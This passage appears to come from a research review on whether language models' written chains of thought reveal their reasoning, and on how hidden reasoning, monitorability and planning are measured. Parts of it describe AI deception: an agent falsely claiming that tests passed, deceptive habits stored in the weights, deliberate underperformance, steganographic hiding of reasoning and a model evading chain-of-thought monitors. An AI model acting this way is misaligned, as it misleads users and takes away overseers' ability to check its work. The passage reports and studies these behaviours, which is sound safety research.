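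Without a chain, a two-layer model could keep track of the running result for about 8 elements, a four-layer model for about 30 and an eight-layer model for about 110. Each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled the number of elements, which shows that the models don't simply work through one element per layer. Rearrangements can be combined in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, so seven rounds are enough for 128 of them. A 60-layer model therefore has enough layers for far longer series than anyone would give it, provided that it learns this method in training. The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow indefinitely, so they don't establish the limit for a particular large model.

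Training often doesn't find a method that the architecture allows. On an easier group of rearrangements, whose ceiling is 1, models without a chain reached only 1/4 at length 128. He and colleagues also trained models to write the running result only after every second element, or less often, and these never did better than guessing. But four-layer models could track about 30 elements without a chain, so combining two per step must be within their depth. These models' failures without writing are therefore a poor guide to what their architecture allows.

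The same caution applies to their tests on larger models. They gave the puzzle in words to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. With its full chain, the largest got 62% right on series of four rearrangements and 29% on series of eight. With filler in place of the chain, no model got more than 3% right at any length. He and colleagues correctly describe this as a return to the baseline. But the models did just as badly on groups with a ceiling of 1, and combining four rearrangements can hardly require more depth than a large model has, so the models had probably never learned to do this puzzle without writing.

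The mathematics results are closer to ordinary use. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the accuracy of four open reasoning models fell by 0.52 to 0.60 when He and colleagues replaced their chains of thought with filler. On AIME24, a harder set of problems from a 2024 American competition, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 0.82. Without the chain, the models still answered 13% to 33% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, and the largest model did best. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 0.045, while shuffling its individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the chain. The model can evidently find the sentence that contains the answer wherever it appears, but can't reassemble scrambled words in a single pass.

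These models had learned to answer after long reasoning, and the experimenters forced them to answer at once, so the surviving accuracy may understate what they could do with practice. *Think Fast* (Gould et al., 2026) instead estimates the longest tasks, measured by the time people need for them, that frontier models can do without a chain of thought. Redwood Research sees a problem with this kind of test too, because a model asked to answer immediately may not try hard or may deliberately underperform. Training it to answer immediately would fix that, but might also teach it new abilities. Such tests give at best a lower bound on hidden reasoning, while circuit depth gives a much higher upper bound.

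### Does low depth prevent hidden deception?

The theorems alone don't establish that low depth is a safety property. The harmful behaviour must also require long serial reasoning, that reasoning must go through the text, and a reader must be able to recognise it there. Much of the doubt is about whether deception needs long reasoning at all.

Redwood Research argues that some tasks require reasoning in sequence, such as setting up an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company, or behaving well throughout training in order to gain power later. A model can consider many strategies in parallel, but it eventually has to develop one, find the problems and revise it, and each revision depends on the previous one. Complexity theory gives this some support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve a standard form of planning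 problem in which each action changes the situation for the next. Like the other theorems, this one is about problems that grow without limit, so it may not apply to a real plot, which might be a small instance.

A single lie takes few steps of reasoning. Suppose an AI agent hasn't run the tests a user asked for. It might reason that the user wants to hear that the tests passed and can't easily check, and so report that they passed. That takes three or four short steps, and the number doesn't grow with the length of the input. Language models also learn from a lot of writing in which people deceive one another. To predict what a liar will say next, a model has to take some account, within one forward pass, of what the liar knows and what the listener believes. It would be surprising if a large model lacked the depth for an ordinary lie.

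A model may also not have to work out the deception each time. Suppose that during training it reasons at length, in text, that claiming success will please whoever grades it, and that the grader rewards the claim. The training algorithm strengthens whatever produced the rewarded answer. After enough repetitions, the model may claim success directly, with no reasoning in the text or the hidden states, because the conclusion of its earlier reasoning is now stored in the weights. Reading its chain of thought during deployment would then reveal nothing about the deception.

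Whether training would store conclusions this way is disputed. Training keeps what improves performance on the training examples, and a conclusion such as "behave well until nobody is watching" doesn't obviously help a model predict the next word or complete a task. The mechanism is more plausible for simple deceptions that often earn reward, such as false claims of success, than for a rare, far-sighted scheme that never came up in training. Smith and colleagues would also class many stored habits as reflexes, like the opossum's, unless the model adjusts them to what its target believes. That distinction matters for understanding the model, but it doesn't change the harm to a user who acts on a false report.

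Low depth should hinder a model most in long deceptions under changing circumstances, where it has to keep its story consistent as people ask questions it didn't anticipate. Stored habits can't cover every question, so the model has to work out some answers on the spot. But developers often train one model on another's outputs, and Redwood Research warns that a low-depth model might learn skills from a deeper one that it could never have worked out itself. Redwood's main worry is steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text, which would let a model carry on long reasoning through its written tokens without a reader noticing.

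## Does the written chain of thought carry the reasoning behind the answer?

A model has to write out its reasoning when a problem takes more sequential steps than its layers allow. Most questions take fewer, so a model may write a chain of thought it doesn't need. Suppose a multiple-choice chemistry question includes a remark that a professor favours option C, and the model writes a paragraph of chemistry and then answers C. The model may have reached C through the chemistry it wrote, or it may have settled on C before writing and made the paragraph fit. It may also have used the chemistry to narrow the choice to two options, then picked C because of the professor's remark, which the text never mentions.

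Each possibility implies a different route from the question to the answer, so an experimenter can try to tell them apart by changing the text.

| Case | Main route | If someone changes the text |
|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on the text | question → text → answer | the answer changes |
| The text follows a settled answer | question → answer → text | the answer stays the same |
| Some of the reasoning is unwritten | question → text → answer, and question → hidden states → answer | the answer may change, but the text doesn't fully explain it |

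Changing the chain of thought can't show that it is complete, because the answer may change even if it depends only partly on the text. To find unwritten influences, the experimenter has to change the question, for example by removing the professor's remark, and check whether the chain of thought reflects any effect this has on the answer. A single response can also contain both text that affects the answer and text that doesn't, since a long chain of thought may determine the answer halfway through and then continue for pages.

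### Inserting a thought

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into models' chains of thought and measured whether the answers changed. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, each with one item that nearly always appears (here, Einstein). They inserted an instruction to leave that item out, phrased as the model's own thinking, and let the model continue. An extreme version gave hatred of humans as the reason, while a plausible version gave a milder one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. They collected 45,000 responses from three open models, with 100 samples per model for each request and condition. They then asked the models why the item was missing, and another model judged whether each explanation acknowledged the inserted reason.

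| Model | Item listed: no hint | Extreme hint | Plausible hint | Reason acknowledged: extreme hint | Plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The question was identical in every condition, so the inserted text must have caused the change. The chain of thought can therefore affect the answer and is not always just commentary. But "NO Einstein" is close to an order, and a model could obey an order in its chain of thought while ignoring most of the reasoning it normally writes there. The lists also have no correct answer, so the question, unlike a chemistry problem, gives the model no reason to reject the inserted thought.

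The models mostly gave unrelated reasons for the omission, such as that Einstein overshadowed other scientists who also deserved a mention. Qwen3-235B acknowledged the plausible reason 71% of the time, so it could evidently retrieve the inserted sentence. Its much lower rate for the extreme reason probably has to do with what that sentence said.

Some of these rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up question only about changed answers, and in another that they asked it about all 30,000 responses with a hint. If they asked it about all of them, some models had to explain why an item was missing from lists that included it. Excluding those lists could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible hints from 35% to as much as 63%, but its rate for extreme hints only from 5% to 7%.

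Hao and colleagues call the false explanations concealment. They report that directions in the hidden states associated with sycophancy and deception became strongly active while the models produced these explanations. This is a correlation, though, and a model might also give a plausible reason without drawing on the inserted sentence at all, much as it would explain a list that somebody else had written. Either way, a reader would have seen the hatred of humans immediately in the chain of thought, but would usually have missed it by relying on the model's later explanation.

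### Which sentences matter

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied reasoning that a model had written itself. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The 20 responses averaged 144 sentences.

To measure the importance of a sentence, they cut the response off just before it and let the model continue 100 times, then did the same with the sentence left in place. Often the model simply rewrote the missing sentence in other words, so they kept only the continuations that began with something different in meaning. They then compared the two sets of final answers:

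importance = D( answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original sentence )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If the model reaches the right answer half the time with a different sentence and 90% of the time with the original, and all the wrong answers are the same, D is

0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 0.74 bits

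If the original sentence raises the rate only to 55%, D is less than 0.01 bits.

Earlier researchers had usually interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. When Bogdan and colleagues did this, the sentences that performed calculations seemed to matter most. When they used resampling instead, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work. Both results make sense because the model can't answer before it has done the arithmetic, but once it has chosen a method, the arithmetic follows almost regardless of how any one line turns out.

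One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculates that five digits at four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, fewer and fewer continuations reach the correct answer, 19. In sentence 13 the model starts to convert the number to decimal, and the share of correct continuations jumps. It then calculates that the number is 419,430, which takes 19 bits. Because this conflicts with its earlier answer of 20, it checks its arithmetic and, in sentence 66, identifies the leading zero. Making the model answer immediately after sentence 13 doesn't reveal that sentence's importance, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

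Bogdan and colleagues also looked for the mechanism inside the model through which such sentences affect later ones. Some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. These heads tended to attend to the same sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Disabling receiver heads lowered accuracy more than disabling random heads did. Sentences that received more of this attention also had somewhat more effect on later sentences in the resampling tests, with an average correlation of 0.22. A sentence's position in the response affects how much attention it receives, which may account for part of the pattern.

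To test causation, they blocked attention to one sentence in every layer and head and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. In the binary-digit problem, this linked sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck the answer of 20, to sentence 43, where it discovers the conflict, and sentence 66, where it explains the conflict. The blocking results agreed with the resampling results in 19 of 20 responses, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. The methods agree much better on the broad structure than on individual links. Blocking also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

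For this model on these problems, the answer did depend on the text. The choice of problems favours that result, because the model sometimes solves them and sometimes fails, so the answer isn't settled at the start. Bogdan and colleagues also left out any text after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, and that text can hardly affect the result. They note that other researchers have deleted or rewritten many sentences in chains of thought with little effect on accuracy, and Hao and colleagues cite cases in which models ignored the chain or silently corrected mistakes in it. Predicting an outcome with a probe before the reasoning ends is also consistent with the answer being settled early, although the earlier sentences may have settled it.

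### Reasoning that the answer fails to use

A model can also write useful reasoning and then use too little of it. Xu and colleagues compared correct and incorrect responses to the same prompts, using their measure of how strongly each step influences later ones. In the lower layers, the incorrect responses depended mostly on the step the model was writing and its neighbours, and much less on the question, a pattern they call shallow lock-in. In the upper layers, the influence of the reasoning faded faster in incorrect responses, which they call deep decay, so the final answer depended mainly on its own wording and the last few steps.

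These patterns could be a symptom of going wrong rather than a cause, so they also tried to repair the flow while the model was running. In the lower layers, their method guarantees a minimum share of attention to earlier material such as the question:

minimum share = min( √( B / (B + S) ), cap )

where B is the number of tokens in the earlier material, S is the number in the current step, and the cap is a fixed limit for each model. With 100 tokens of question and 300 in the current step, the minimum is √(100 / 400), or 50%, unless the cap is lower. If the question is getting less than this, the method moves attention to it from the current step and leaves attention to all other tokens unchanged. In the upper layers, the method averages what the heads hold about the previous step and adds a little of it to the first hidden state of the next one.

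Accuracy rose for all five models across six sets of mathematics, science and programming problems, with the largest gains on competition-style questions. Xu and colleagues did not retrain the models.

The gains suggest that some wrong answers came from a weak connection to the question or to earlier steps. They don't isolate the connection between the finished reasoning and the answer, because the method was also active while the models wrote their reasoning and may have improved it.

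### Testing whether a reader could tell

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that a chain of thought can give developers useful evidence for monitoring a model even if it doesn't faithfully explain how the model reached its answer. For instance, a model might misdescribe how it found a bug but still mention that it edited the tests. Monitorability measures how useful the chain of thought is as evidence of this kind.

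OpenAI measures monitorability with tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025). In each test, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did.

In an intervention test, as in the example of the professor's remark, experimenters add something to the input, such as a hint, and compare responses with and without it to see whether it affects the answers. The monitor has to judge from the chain of thought whether the hint influenced the answer.

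Process tests use tasks that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. If the model answers correctly, it presumably used one of these methods, and the monitor has to find it in the chain of thought. A correct answer without the necessary steps in the text suggests that the model did them in its hidden states or remembered the result.

In outcome-property tests, the experimenters can measure a property of the model's behaviour independently. For example, they might give the model a programming task that can't be completed honestly, check whether it cheated, and test whether the monitor can predict the cheating from the reasoning.

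Intervention tests are the hardest to score, because nobody can tell whether a hint caused one particular answer or the model would have given it anyway. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets out the calculation. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 20% without it. The hint accounts for at least 40 of the 60 percentage points, so a good monitor should flag at least two-thirds of the hinted answers. If it flags half of them, its true positive rate is

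0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75

The score, called g-mean², multiplies this by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, which measure how often the monitor correctly raises no flag when the hint is present and when it is absent. If both rates are 0.9, the score is 0.75 × √(0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.68. A monitor that flags everything scores zero. But a monitor that flags the right proportion of hinted answers gets full credit for its true positives even if it flags the wrong ones.

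*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* applies these tests to DiffusionGemma, a text-diffusion model, and to an ordinary Gemma model. The two were about equally monitorable, even though DiffusionGemma's chains of thought were shorter and shorter ones are generally harder to monitor. More room for unwritten computation therefore doesn't always make a model harder to monitor. The comparison doesn't cover misbehaviour, because DiffusionGemma didn't misbehave on the one outcome-property dataset available.

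### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which served as the monitor for both models. When Sol could read only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra for most chain lengths, though the gap narrowed for longer chains. It also did worse on Astra for most chain lengths when it could see everything, but better when it could see only actions and final outputs.

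Astra's chains of thought were shorter and more often empty, which explains most of the gap. In three of the test environments, the gap largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. It remained in two others, one about destructive actions and one about health questions that included a patient's opinion. In those two, the experimenters' change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. We would expect this pattern if the change influenced the answers without appearing in the written reasoning.

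Some differences came from wording. On impossible programming tasks, Astra often described its workaround as normal restructuring of the code, while Sol wrote more openly about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment. Astra's better score for visible actions is only partly good news. In two environments, its final answers mentioned the experimenters' hint more often than Sol's. In another, where both models leaked confidential figures, Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully.

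OpenAI separately measured controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The text clearly didn't carry the answer, but recalling a name takes little serial reasoning, so this doesn't show that Astra could solve a long problem the same way.

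High controllability doesn't necessarily mean low monitorability. Across 12 models, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) finds that the relationship between the two depends on which instruction the models follow and which monitorability test is used. In OpenAI's adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests and found that Astra followed instructions about its chain of thought in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Without a chain of thought, Astra could solve mathematics problems with an estimated difficulty of 30.9 minutes half the time, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. It could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed and more often unclear. The institute didn't test whether Astra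 evades monitors in practice and made no claim about how monitorable Astra is overall.

OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It says that controllability and the ability to do tasks without a chain of thought both rose during reinforcement learning, and it is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture don't explain the rise in controllability. That leaves open whether the architecture helped Astra do more without a chain of thought.

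### Reading the unwritten part

As models write out less of their reasoning, developers have more reason to look for it in the hidden states. OpenAI lists this approach among the alternatives it is studying. A probe can find only a property someone chose in advance, but two methods Anthropic published in 2026 produce open-ended descriptions.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It improves on the logit lens by first translating a middle layer's hidden state into the last layer's format. For each layer l, the researchers compute

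J(l) = average of ∂h(j, L) / ∂h(i, l)

where L is the last layer, i is a position and j is the same position or a later one. The derivative is a table that records how much each number in the final hidden state would change if each number in the earlier one changed slightly. They average it over positions and over 1,000 texts. Multiplying a hidden state by J(l) and converting the result into vocabulary scores gives a list of words which that hidden state tends to make the model say, now or later.

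The lens averages a hidden state's effect over many texts. If a user asks whether Paris is the capital of France, a hidden state that represents Paris might make the model more likely to say "yes". But across many conversations, it mostly makes the model more likely to say "Paris", so the lens returns "Paris".

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, its output contained only the count. While it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". The lens's word lists are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they become predictions of the next token.

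Gurnee and colleagues argue that these representations work like the global workspace described in a neuroscience theory. In that theory, many specialised processes run separately in the brain, and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once. In the model, the corresponding information is what a few of the lens's word directions can describe at any moment. The model can put this information into words, keep it active when instructed to, and use it for different tasks, but most of the model's processing takes place outside the workspace.

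The researchers tested this with causal interventions. In one, they measured how strongly a hidden state pointed in the directions of two words, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. If a model is silently working out how many legs a spider has, swapping "spider" for "ant" should change its answer from eight to six. They also suppressed the whole workspace. The model still wrote fluently, understood its input and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Because it stayed fluent, general damage is a less likely explanation for those struggles, though difficult tasks may be more sensitive to any disturbance.

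In another test, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations without interruptions, where words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens. Removing the representations of those words largely reversed the improvement. This is good evidence that the model used them, and that what a model is inclined to say can affect its behaviour even when it doesn't say it.

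Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens captures the workspace only approximately. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may miss a concept that has no one-word name. The number of words allowed in a description is also somewhat arbitrary. A list without suspicious words is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't reasoning about something suspicious.

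Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, produce full descriptions rather than lists of words. They train two language models together. The verbaliser receives a hidden state and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recreate the hidden state:

hidden state → description → reconstructed hidden state

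Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser and reconstructor for a close match. Nobody knows the correct descriptions, but this training doesn't require them. If the verbaliser leaves out something important, the reconstructor has less information and the match gets worse.

Reconstruction is also the built-in check on faithfulness, but the reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The two models could in principle develop a private code in which odd word choices convey information that no human reader would notice. According to a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, the descriptions nevertheless read as plausible interpretations and, in the researchers' quantitative evaluations, became more informative during training. A description can be informative overall and still contain a false detail, particularly one that the reconstructor doesn't use. Researchers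 could test such a detail more directly by changing it in the description, putting the reconstructed hidden state back into the model, and checking whether the output changes to match.

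## What signs of planning ahead have been found inside language models?

If a model plans how a line of verse will end, its hidden states must contain information about the ending before it writes the beginning. If it compares several endings, its hidden states should also represent the ones it doesn't choose, at least until it commits to one. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues look for both signs. The first is more essential, because a model could settle on one ending immediately, without representing any alternatives, and still be planning.

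Both signatures can appear without a plan, so researchers also need a causal test. They change the early hidden state and check whether the later output changes as it should if the supposed plan is real. Suppose the hidden state at a line break contains a plan to end the next line on "rabbit". If they replace it with a plan to end on "green", the next line should end on "green", and the words before it should change to lead up to the new ending.

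### Information about later tokens

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small language models from scratch, using the design of GPT-3 Small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. They measured how much a model's computation on a prompt has in common with its computation several tokens later. A 20-token prompt in a 12-layer model produces 220 hidden states below the top layer. That is far too much detail to measure what the computations share by counting, so they worked in four steps.

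1. An encoder network reads all of these hidden states and produces one short list of numbers. The method compares this list with a fixed set of such lists, the codebook, and keeps only the number of the closest entry. That number is the prompt's code. During training, a decoder network tries to rebuild the original hidden states from the entry. The better it succeeds, the more the code has captured.
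2. A second encoder and codebook do the same for the top-layer hidden state behind each token that the model goes on to write.
3. Over a whole dataset, the researchers count how often each prompt code occurs together with each later code.
4. They compute the mutual information I from these counts and divide it by the largest value in the same experiment:

relative information at step τ = I(prompt code; code at step τ) / largest I at any step

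Here τ is 0 for the first token the model writes, 1 for the next, and so on.

Compression also makes the results more meaningful, because the full hidden states still contain the prompt, so a measurement on them could be high even if the model had worked out nothing. A single code can hold only the larger differences between prompts, so the method comes closer to measuring whether information about a later step is prominent in the hidden states.

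One of the tasks used an artificial language whose grammar determines which tokens may follow which. The models read the first 8 to 24 tokens of a sentence and wrote the rest. The prompt code had the most information about the first token they wrote, and about a fifth as much about the token ten places later. A larger model with 0.3 billion weights showed the same rapid decline. Since the grammar's rules are mostly local, a model gains little from preparing for distant tokens.

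The other main task was to find a path through a network of numbered nodes. A simplified prompt might list the links 1–5, 5–9, 9–2, 1–7, 7–4 and 4–2 in random order. Node 1 is always the start and node 2 the goal, so both 1 5 9 2 and 1 7 4 2 are correct. The other numbers are arbitrary, so the model has to work out from the links where each node leads.

On paths of this length, the prompt code contained more information about the second intermediate node (9 or 4) than about the first (5 or 7), even though the model has to write the first one sooner. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to solving a maze backwards from the exit. They also suggest that the links leave less uncertainty about the last node before the goal, which would make it easier to encode early. Either way, a model that prepared only for its next token would not produce this pattern. On longer paths, with four intermediate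 nodes, the code still contained a fairly large amount of information about later nodes.

### Alternatives the model does not choose

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested whether a model retains alternatives to the path it writes. Each path-finding prompt contained two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. For the prompts the model solved, they measured how much information the prompt code contained about the correct path that the model did not write, then divided this by how much it contained about the decoy. The ratio should be close to 1 if the hidden states merely recorded which nodes were in the prompt.

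| Training | Nodes in path | Unused correct path ÷ decoy | Paths solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 4 | 7.60 | 92% |
| Predict the next token | 6 | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens at once | 4 | 6.29 | 88% |
| Predict several tokens at once | 6 | 1.82 | 85% |

The models therefore represented the unused solution much more strongly than the decoy on short paths, but only slightly more strongly on long paths. Training a model to predict several tokens at once, which might have encouraged it to prepare further ahead, made no consistent difference.

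A ratio can be large because its denominator is small, so 7.60 doesn't mean that the unused path was strongly represented in absolute terms. It also doesn't show that the model compared the two paths. The model might trace every route out of node 1 in parallel and write whichever scores highest, leaving the other one behind as a by-product. Testing this would require deleting the unused path from the hidden states and seeing whether the model's choices changed, but this experiment included no interventions. The models were also tiny and trained only on these puzzles, and the ratios are averages over many prompts.

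### Predicting a response from its prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for early information in ordinary chat models. They took the hidden states at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained probes to predict six properties of the coming response:

- how long it would be
- how many steps a mathematical solution would take
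- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth.

Dong and colleagues tested four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights, along with the versions of these models from before chat training. The probes beat chance on all six properties. For Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct, predicted and actual response lengths had a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean that the probe put all the responses in the right order. The correlation for the number of reasoning steps was 0.82. When they trained the probes on one set of prompts and tested them on another, the two correlations fell to 0.64 and 0.66. The probes also predicted responses better than the models did when asked, so a developer couldn't get the same information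 by asking the model.

Some researchers conclude that models plan part of the response while reading the prompt, but much of what a response will be like can be predicted from the request itself. A request for a haiku leads to a shorter response than a request for an essay, and a classifier that read only the prompt could predict this difference without access to the model. To show that the hidden states add information, a probe trained on them would have to beat such a classifier, not just random guessing.

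The multiple-choice result is the most interesting because the model writes its explanation before its answer. It may have chosen an option before it started explaining, or it may have reasoned honestly about a question whose answer was easy to foresee.

### Changing a planned rhyme

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a causal test for planning. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they built an attribution graph for the word "rabbit", important parts of the route led back to the line break. There, before the model had written any of the second line, the sound of "grab it" activated features for words that rhyme with it, which in turn activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model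 to improvise, choosing each word as it went along and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

The interventions changed the ending as we would expect if the model were planning ahead. With the "rabbit" features suppressed at the line break, the model tended to end on "habit" instead. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, stress that the middle of the line also changed, from a comparison ("like a starving rabbit") to a plain statement ("was a powerful habit"). A separate graph for the word "like" showed that the "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which promoted "like".

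The Anthropic researchers then turned down "rabbit" and "habit" and turned up "green" at one position after another. The change affected the last word only when they made it at the line break. This is good evidence that the model used the information from that position, and that adding "green" didn't make the word more likely regardless of position.

Researchers also inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line on the corresponding word in 70% of cases. After a line about the moon's gentle light, the original second line ended on "the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, the model wrote about a meadow's "verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote about the path of "a lone white rabbit". In another poem, inserting "rabbit" produced a line ending on "a timid hare", so the feature in that case seems to have represented the animal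 more than the particular word.

Anthropic's researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder missed some plans or the model doesn't always make one. Maar and colleagues add that the evidence comes from a few examples in a single model, which outsiders can't examine. They also note that training the kind of transcoder Anthropic used takes days on expensive hardware, even for a modest model. Later researchers have mostly studied open models, often using simpler methods.

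### Do other models plan their rhymes?

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* repeats the carrot couplet experiment with Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. Its test for planning is stricter than the two requirements described earlier, because suppressing a feature must change the planned word, the next token, and at least one token between them. This rules out cases like Texas and Austin. Gemma completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but it improvised the rhyme, since no feature passed the test at any point in the line. Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where the model combined information about the rhyming sound with information about compulsion from "had to grab".

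Maar and colleagues credit models with more planning, based on tests of 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They used steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a hidden state while the model runs. To change a couplet's rhyme from words like "sick" to words like "pain", they averaged the hidden states at the end of many lines with each rhyme, took the difference between the averages, and added 1.5 times that difference at a single position in the first line. Nearly all the models then rhymed with the new sound about as often as they rhymed without steering. The main exceptions were models that already rhymed poorly.

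This result alone doesn't show that the model planned ahead. Steering the last word of the first line changes the model's record of how that line ended, so a model that checked the rhyme only just before the last word of the second line would also switch to the new rhyme.

Their second measurement addresses this problem. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what remained. One second line was "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the model had been writing towards a rhyme with "brick" all along, "And stood for years, enduring every" should lead to words like "trick" more often than chance, even without the first line. This happened in all 23 models, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as strongly.

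Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in question answering. Steering an answer from "eye" towards "heart" at the question mark also made the models write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun. In Gemma-2-9B, however, the attention heads that mattered for rhymes contributed little here, so the model seems to use separate mechanisms for the two tasks rather than a general planner.

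Hanna and Ameisen found weaker evidence of planning in rhymes written by Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the largest models adopted the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with an ordinary rhyming rate of about 60%. To test whether the rest of the second line had adapted too, they removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under steering, then had the model complete each while steering it towards the new rhyme. It reached the new rhyme equally often from both, so the different wording of the steered line did not make the new rhyme any more likely.

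The disagreement is partly about how early in a line the model starts preparing for the rhyme. In Hanna and Ameisen's graphs, the model begins the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line" become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the rhyming sound is stored. In a few graphs, a feature for a particular word also became active slightly early, such as "night" before the model wrote "in the night". Maar and colleagues found that in Gemma-2-9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of steering's effect in four couplets. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout, but make a substantial difference only at certain positions, usually late in the second line. Both findings fit a model that has the rhyme available from the start but prepares for it only in the last few words. Claude's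 choice of "rabbit" before the first word of the line looks like a more advanced form of planning.

### Plans and competing plans in computer code

Code is a useful second test because a program often needs something early that makes sense only given what comes later. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* examines 60 short programming tasks that the chat version of Gemma-2-2B solves. Its method labels 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and the other 36 are unclear. In some of the unclear cases, suppressing a feature turned the output into nonsense, which could mean that the intervention removed a plan or just broke the model.

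In one task where the model planned ahead, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. In Python, the name of the list must be followed by a comma and then an instruction containing the number 1, which refers to the second element. When the model was about to write the comma, features that promoted "1" were already active. When researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

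The version of the model without chat training solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. One task it failed was to write a formula for the tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. Both versions had features for the "2" that the correct formula needs, but the one without chat training also had features for a minus sign that belongs to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. This goes further than the path-finding ratios, because it shows that removing one represented alternative can lead the model to produce another.

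The evidence for when these plans begin is less convincing. The method traces the plan for the "2" back to the first layer at the word "find", in the instruction to find a tetrahedral number. The model has not yet read what to find at that point, so its hidden state would be identical for any task that starts with the same words and can't contain a plan for this formula. Suppressing a feature there evidently changes what the model writes later, but that effect is a general influence rather than a plan, so the method is wrong at least about where the plan begins. Other cases, such as the comma, don't have this problem.

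### Does planning grow with scale?

Hanna and Ameisen's clearest evidence on the effect of model size comes from the choice between "a" and "an". Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always wrote "a". The share of cases where a model correctly wrote "an" rose steadily with size and passed 80% only at 14 billion weights. The smaller models could often work out the coming word. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", some could calculate the answer but still produced "are 1 dog", apparently because they could not use the answer in time to choose the verb.

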